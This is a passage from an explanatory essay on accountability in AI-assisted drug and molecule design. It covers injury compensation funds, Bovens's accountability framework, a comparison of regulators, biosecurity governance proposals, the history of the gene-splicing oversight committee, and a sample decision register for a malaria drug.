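| US routine vaccines | A tax of 75 cents per disease that a dose prevents | A listed injury within a set time, or proof of cause | $250,000 for death, and the same for pain and suffering |
| US emergency products | Federal budget | Strong evidence of direct cause | One year to claim, no appeal to a court |
| UK vaccines | State | Severe disability, probably caused by the vaccine | A single payment of £120,000 |
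| Japan, most medicines | A levy on drug companies | Serious harm from a properly used drug | Excludes some cancer drugs |

The American fund for routine vaccines has paid out about $5 billion since 1988. Claimants don't have to prove the cause of listed injuries, which makes claims quicker than lawsuits. In exchange, the law protects manufacturers from claims that a vaccine's design was defective, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). The same idea can fail, as it has with the fund for emergency products, which covers COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. By 2025 that fund had received about 14,000 pandemic-related claims and paid a few dozen. If the law also takes away injured people's right to sue, a fund that rarely pays leaves them worse off than a court would.

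A fund can pay the patient quickly and then recover the money from the company at fault. This can preserve the company's reason to be careful, which critics say funds remove. State health bodies in Denmark, Iceland and France recover money this way, according to Legal 500's article on class actions. French patients used this kind of scheme after Mediator, a diabetes drug widely prescribed for weight loss, damaged their heart valves. Japan also gives companies a reason to be careful by charging a higher levy to those whose drugs have led to payments.

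A levy would be affordable for most new drugs. If a medicine seriously injures 200 of its first million users and the fund pays each of them $500,000, the bill is $100 million, or $100 per user. That adds little to the price of a cancer treatment, but it is about a hundred times the price of a course of malaria pills. For a malaria drug, the donors who promise to buy it would have to finance the fund too, and they should commit the money in the purchase contract before the first dose is sold.

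## Giving each decision to an institution that can answer for it

Someone has to run a compensation fund and explain to a family why their claim was turned down. Someone must also be responsible for priority lists, screening rules and decisions to drop a molecule. Much of AI molecular design happens without accountability, because nobody has to defend these decisions to a body that can impose consequences.

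### Telling accountability from openness

That idea of accountability comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, wanted a way to test whether European Union officials answered to anyone. His seven-part test requires a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body that the actor answers to. The actor must have a duty to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum must be able to ask questions and pass judgement. The actor must also face possible consequences.

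A drug company that applies for authorisation is clearly accountable, since FDA reviewers can question it for months and then refuse the drug. But if Isomorphic Labs published its target diseases, it would still not have to defend them to anyone. When a James Lind Alliance partnership tells a funder what patients want, patients have a say beforehand, but nobody has to justify afterwards what the funder did. Bovens calls the first of these transparency and the second participation, rather than accountability. Transparency can give a forum the facts it needs to question a company, but only if such a forum exists.

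The consequences need not come from the forum itself. Government auditors usually cannot punish an agency they criticise, but a parliament that reads the audit can put pressure on the minister, and bad publicity can end a career.

Accountability often breaks down because too many people share a decision, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. By the time a drug injures someone, the chemist who chose the molecule may have left, and the manager who set the toxicity threshold may have copied it from an older project. Bovens attributes such conduct to "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". An outsider can hold the whole organisation responsible, or the person at the top, or every member equally, or each person for their own part. Injured patients do best by holding the company responsible, because they don't have to find out which person did what. Preventing the next injury also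 requires records of each person's part in the decision.

A regulator can also have to answer to too many bodies, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Courts ask the FDA whether it followed the law, while Congress may ask why it was slow and patients' groups why it was hasty. Under that pressure, an agency may respond to whoever complains loudest.

### Six criteria for choosing a body

Whoever assigns a decision can check six things about the institution that will make it. The institution needs the legal power to stop or require an action, the information to judge well, and money for staff and tests. It should be independent of people who would gain from a particular decision. Its geographical reach should match the harm, since DNA suppliers operate internationally and polluted rivers cross borders. It should also answer to a forum that can question and sanction it.

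| Body | Legal power | Information | Independence | Money | Reach | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Over its own projects | The most about its molecules | Low | Varies widely | Wherever it operates | Shareholders, courts |
| AI laboratory | Over access to models it has not released openly | Knows the model, rarely the user's molecule | Low | Varies widely | Worldwide | Courts, and regulators for the largest general models |
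| Public funder | Over conditions on its grants | Applications and progress reports | Good towards companies, weaker towards ministers | Depends on yearly budgets | Its grant holders | Legislature, auditors |
| Drug regulator | Can refuse or withdraw a drug | Full trial records, little about discovery | Fairly good, though company fees pay part of the cost | Good in rich countries | One country or the EU | Courts, legislature |
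| Chemical regulator | Can restrict a chemical if it shows the risk | What companies submit | Varies with the government | Short | One country or the EU | Courts, legislature |
| NIST | Little of its own, can test and verify | Its own test results | Good | Depends on Congress | US, though other countries can copy its standards | Commerce Department, Congress |
| Legislature | Can create or abolish most of the others | Relies on experts and lobbyists | Open to lobbying | Controls the budget | One country or the EU | Voters, courts |
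| WHO | Mostly recommends | What countries report | Limited by its donors and members | Mostly voluntary gifts | Most countries, but the US left in January 2026 | Its member countries |
| OPCW | Can inspect declared sites | Declarations and inspections | Limited by its members | Members' dues | 193 countries | Its member countries |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Bans the weapons, has no inspectors | Voluntary reports, which many members skip | Has only a small support office | Very little | Nearly 190 countries | Meetings of members, UN Security Council |

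Adding up an institution's scores across a row would be misleading, because one serious failure can make it unfit for the job. For example, NIST can design a fair test for DNA suppliers, but nobody will run the test if Congress doesn't fund NIST.

Most bodies that can punish someone have authority only within certain borders, while global bodies mostly give advice. The OPCW comes closest to combining enforcement power with global reach, but only for chemicals. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a surprise inspection of another, although none did so in the convention's first 25 years. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has never had inspectors. Negotiators spent six years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

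Company boards have the most information about a molecule but the least independence, so they should choose which molecules to pursue and another body should decide whether the public can take them. NIST is well suited to writing tests, but an agency that can fine or exclude suppliers has to act on the results. Legislatures are poorly suited to judging individual molecules, but they have to close gaps in the law because only they can give the other bodies new powers and money.

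### Rules that begin after the design

At a hackathon in April 2026, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues tried to map those gaps for models that design proteins (*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, 2026). They started from a database of 361 such models and could assign 103 to a country, including 42 to the United States and 11 to Britain. They then collected 14 American and four British laws, policies and guidance documents, and checked whether each created an enforceable duty, such as getting a licence or filing a report, that applied before anyone made physical material.

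They found none that did. The closest American rules applied when someone ordered DNA or began a covered experiment. Export controls did not clearly cover a trained model's files. Britain's biological security strategy identified the risk but was not binding.

A hackathon paper is weak evidence on a point of law. No lawyer checked the readings, and the team gave no formal ratings. One reference lists authors called Smith, Jones and Doe, which looks like a leftover placeholder. The database left out ProteinMPNN, one of the most widely used design tools, but missing models matter little to a conclusion about what the laws require. According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), two of the American policies have since been replaced, the 2024 rules on risky research by the July policy and the DNA screening framework by NSTM-6. Both replacements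 still apply to experiments and orders.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a more experienced group, reached a similar view. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) concludes that no federal framework requires AI developers to evaluate biological risk before they release a model. California's AI safety law covers only models trained with far more computing than protein-design tools use. The hackathon team's main finding is therefore probably right for the United States.

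Not every design needs a rule. Chemists can sketch molecules without a license, and screening orders is a sufficient check on most designs. The lack of a rule matters for the few models dangerous enough to need managed access.

Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, who directs bioethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics in California, claims in *AI And Drug Development Decisions* (2026) that no drug company has appointed an executive solely accountable for AI-driven drug decisions. He gives no source, and proving the claim would mean checking every company. Even if it is true, it is less alarming than it sounds, because a head of research can answer for a choice of molecule whether or not she used an AI model to make it.

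In Hayes-Mota's account, when someone asks who is accountable, the chief data officer refers the question to the chief scientific officer, who refers it to the model's developers, who reply that they built a tool and scientists make the decisions. Each answer is partly true. Hayes-Mota suggests that boards ask whether the company documents how staff can overrule a model, and whether anyone reviews the cases in which they did. If nobody has ever overruled the model, either it is extremely good or staff have stopped checking it.

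### One authority for biological risk

Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority*, found that American rules on biological risk are spread over at least eight programmes, with no agency clearly in charge. They propose a single federal agency, separate from any body that funds or promotes research. It would set rules for every laboratory, whoever funds the work, and publish as much of its reasoning as security allows. Scientists could appeal to a review board that included outside experts. Snyder and colleagues note that Switzerland, Canada and Britain regulate through fewer agencies and still have very productive scientists, which at least shows that tighter organisation need not ruin research.

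Others want something similar for different reasons. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that merging programmes would save money by removing duplication. NTI (2025) also wants the agency to serve as an innovation hub. This is risky because an agency that promotes an industry may regulate it too leniently. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Snyder and colleagues reduce this risk by separating the office that advises scientists from the one that regulates them.

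The proposed agency would have a single director whom the President could remove only for good cause. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down that arrangement at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The President could therefore probably remove the new director at will, which would make the agency less independent than its designers intend.

A narrower proposal, the Risky Research Review Act, would create a board to make final decisions on federal funding for high-risk biology. Redfield and Moffit (2026), in *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, support taking that power from the NIH, which funds much of the work. The bill provides $30 million a year and requires GAO to audit the board, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 1864 (119th) Bill Overview*. Herrin's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*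 reports that a Senate committee approved the bill by 11 votes to two in July 2025. The board would control only federal grants, so it would not cover private laboratories. The bill lapses when this Congress ends in January.

Microbiologists have reason to fear central power. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to the NIH on behalf of 40 organisations to protest against the 2025 suspensions of research grants. A year later it objected that the July policy's categories were too broad. When eight programmes each set their own rules, a bad rule affects only some laboratories, but a bad rule from a single authority affects every laboratory until someone corrects it. Centralising power is therefore safer if appeals are quick.

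Some critics of rigid rules still want central leadership. *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects to reviews that focus on federally funded proposals. It calls for flexible oversight throughout a project, coordinated from the top of government.

Any regulator faces the problem that nobody knows which safety rules work best. Snyder and colleagues cite a 1979 analysis of more than 4,000 infections caught in laboratories, which could not identify the immediate cause in 80% of cases. A single authority could fund better studies and would suit pathogens, but other agencies would still regulate medicines and industrial chemicals, so it could not govern all of AI molecular design.

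### Trying out rules at NIST

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), S. 3741, which would make all DNA suppliers screen, also addresses the shortage of evidence. It would give NIST a year to open a "biotechnology governance sandbox", a protected setting for testing biosecurity tools and ways of regulating them. Outside experts would take part, and NIST would report each year on which approaches looked promising. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, welcome the bill as a practical start on fixing what they see as a lack of clear, accountable oversight.

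The White House would have 90 days to review all federal biosecurity powers and write a plan that addresses whether the country needs a new agency, and another 90 days to start carrying it out. This timetable is awkward because the plan could be running six months before the sandbox opened. Officials would have to consider the sandbox's findings later, but agencies would already have started to reorganise. The bill also sets aside no money for any of this.

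The Office of Senator Tom Cotton lists Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the bill's backers. Their help with the sandbox would be useful, since they know how screening fails in practice, but it would also give them a way to shape the rules in their own favor. The bill's surprise tests, held at random intervals, offer some protection against that. A supplier that failed would get a grace period, then face damages of up to $750,000. The bill also forbids customers who receive federal money to buy from a supplier that breaks the rules, and for a large firm, losing all those customers would be the worse penalty.

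### A named person, an auditor or a world body

Hayes-Mota wants a specific person to review and sign off on each important AI-assisted decision. EU law already requires drug companies to have a "qualified person" certify every batch of medicine before sale, and another oversee safety monitoring. Extending the idea to design would add little burden, but the reviewer must be able to judge what she signs. If a model ranks 40,000 compounds, reviewing each for one minute would take about 17 working weeks. She could more sensibly sign off on the scoring criteria, the evidence that the model works on that chemistry, and the shortlist.

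A company that must name a responsible person could choose a scapegoat who is senior enough to blame but too junior to stop a project. The rule should therefore give that person the power to stop a project and require the company to record each time a superior overrules her.

An independent auditor could run a company's toxicity model on compounds with unpublished results and check whether staff followed the company's procedures. The usual weakness is that the company chooses and pays the auditor. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. It missed or tolerated one of the largest accounting frauds in American history. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and bill the company. Even then, an auditor can confirm that a laboratory follows its rules without knowing whether the rules reduce harm.

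An international body could reach suppliers that no national law covers. As ChinaTalk observes, one lightly regulated supplier can defeat screening for everyone. But governments that could not agree on inspections for biological weapons are unlikely to accept them for drug design, where the trade secrets are worth more. Snyder and colleagues report that existing international guidance on laboratory safety suffers from weak institutions and lack of money. Hopkins prefers to align American screening rules with the voluntary standards of the International Organization for Standardization, and to use the US government's buying power to spread them. This would be faster than a treaty, but it would give the largest buyers most of the influence. For new toxic chemicals, the OPCW already has the members, the inspectors and the legal ban, so expanding its work makes more sense than creating a new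 body.

### The committee that watched over gene splicing

American biologists have helped create an oversight body for a feared new technology before. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to postpone some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They also asked the NIH to set up a committee, and the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee existed by October. After a conference at Asilomar in California, the NIH issued guidelines in 1976 that banned some experiments and required physical precautions for others, based on their estimated risk.

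The committee's best achievement was relaxing its own rules. As experiments accumulated without the feared harm, it moved whole classes of work into less restrictive categories, and by the early 1980s most recombinant DNA research was exempt. Snyder and colleagues single out the NIH guidelines as a possible exception to the general rule that biosafety requirements only grow. The committee also met in public, and from 1978 about a third of its members came from outside science. No epidemic came from gene splicing, but the committee cannot take all the credit, because the hazard may never have been as large as people feared.

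It was much weaker at enforcement. The guidelines were binding on institutions that received NIH money, while companies complied voluntarily. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed its own law in 1977 to cover every laboratory in the city. In the 1990s the committee publicly reviewed gene therapy trials, but it lost its power to approve them in 1997. Two years later Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. When the NIH asked about other trials that used the same type of virus, it learned of 691 serious adverse events. The guidelines required researchers to report such events promptly, but they had done so for only 39. The NIH ended the committee's gene therapy reviews in 2019, saying that the FDA and local committees now did the work.

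A committee for biological design tools could copy the public meetings and the practice of loosening rules as evidence accumulates. It would also need a law requiring laboratories, including private ones, to report, and an agency willing to penalize those that don't.

### A decision register for a malaria drug

Institutions will take years to reform, but a funder can write a decision register in an afternoon to find the decisions that nobody answers for. For example, a charity might want a malaria medicine for small children who cannot keep tablets down. It pays a start-up to design a small molecule using an AI laboratory's model, and a larger company will make and sell the drug. The register lists who should take each decision, and its last column shows whether any law or established practice makes someone answer for it now.

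| Step | Who decides | On what evidence | Who can appeal | Who pays if it goes wrong | Record kept | Owner today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the disease and write the target product profile | The charity's trustees | Child deaths, existing research, parents' accounts | Patients and rejected applicants, to people who did not score | The charity, in wasted grants | Ranking, weights and reasons, published | Yes |
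| Decide who may use the design model | The AI laboratory's head of safety | Tests of what the model could help someone make | Refused users, to an outside reviewer | The laboratory, if it hid a known fault | Test results, refusals by country | **No owner** |
| Choose which molecules to make and which to drop | The start-up's head of chemistry | Model scores, and the model's errors on similar compounds | The charity's scientists, to the start-up's board | The start-up and the charity, in wasted work | Model version, shortlist, reasons, overrides | **No owner** |
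| Supply DNA for the parasite protein used in tests | The supplier's screening manager | Screening result, customer's identity | The start-up, to a senior reviewer | The supplier, in penalties and lost customers | Order and checks, kept eight years | Only for some buyers |
| Start trials in people | Regulator and ethics committee in each trial country | Animal studies, manufacturing data, consent forms | The start-up, under national law | The start-up, through trial insurance | Protocol in a public registry | Yes |
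| Authorise the medicine | Each country's drug regulator | Phase 3 results in small children | The company, under national law | The company that sells it | Assessment with reasons, published | Yes |
| Buy and distribute it | Health ministries and donors | Authorisation, WHO advice, price | Rival makers and patients' groups, to the ministry | Donors and ministries | Contract and price, published | Yes |
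| Watch for rare harms | One lead regulator, chosen by the buying countries | Pooled reports, registry of the first 15,000 users | The company and doctors, to a panel from the buying countries | The company, which funds the registry | Reports and the response to each, published | Each country alone |
| Compensate an injured child | The compensation fund's administrator | Medical records, time since the dose | The family, to independent doctors | Donors' fund, then the company if at fault | Decision with reasons, without names | **No owner** in most countries |

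The AI laboratory may have a head of safety who takes access seriously, but nobody outside can require her to explain a refusal or a release. The start-up's chemists choose molecules every week without having to tell anyone what they rejected. Because the charity is paying, it can correct both problems by contract, demanding the start-up's records and using only models whose developers accept an outside review.

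Compensation needs more than a contract with the start-up, which may be bankrupt by the time a child falls ill. Donors have paid for compensation before, through the no-fault fund that COVAX, the scheme that shared COVID-19 vaccines, set up for 92 poorer countries in 2021. The countries with the most malaria often have the fewest staff to monitor safety. By WHO's rating, fewer than a dozen of Africa's 54 countries had a stable, well-functioning medicines regulator in 2025. A lead regulator would search the other countries' reports together, so that each didn't have to search a handful alone.

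A complete register can still fail, and circular responsibility is the easiest failure to spot. If the drug damaged some children's livers, investigators might learn that the start-up had dropped a similar molecule with a better toxicity score. The head of chemistry might blame the ranking, the AI laboratory might cite its terms of use, and the start-up's board might reply that the charity's profile never mentioned the liver. If anyone following these answers through the register is sent back to someone already asked, nobody was responsible for the decision. Government policies can have the same fault. According to Nextgov, the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote that researchers, institutions and funders will all be accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk research. Unless the detailed rules divide the work, each can assume that one of the others did it.

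NIST's part in DNA screening could become an unfunded mandate, and deadlines often slip before the money runs out. NTI points out that the White House issued NSTM-6 fifteen months after the deadline in its own executive order. The charity should list a budget and a date for every duty in the register, including the cost of the lead regulator's staff, because a duty without a budget will probably not be done.

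Unpublished reasons are harder to notice, because the record column looks full. An entry such as "Compound 12 rejected, March" records what happened but gives a forum nothing to question. The start-up will object that its reasons are trade secrets. Some are, and it could deposit those with the regulator, which would open them if the drug harmed someone. The charity can publish the rest. It should also withhold the next payment whenever the head of chemistry leaves and nobody has taken over her line in the register.
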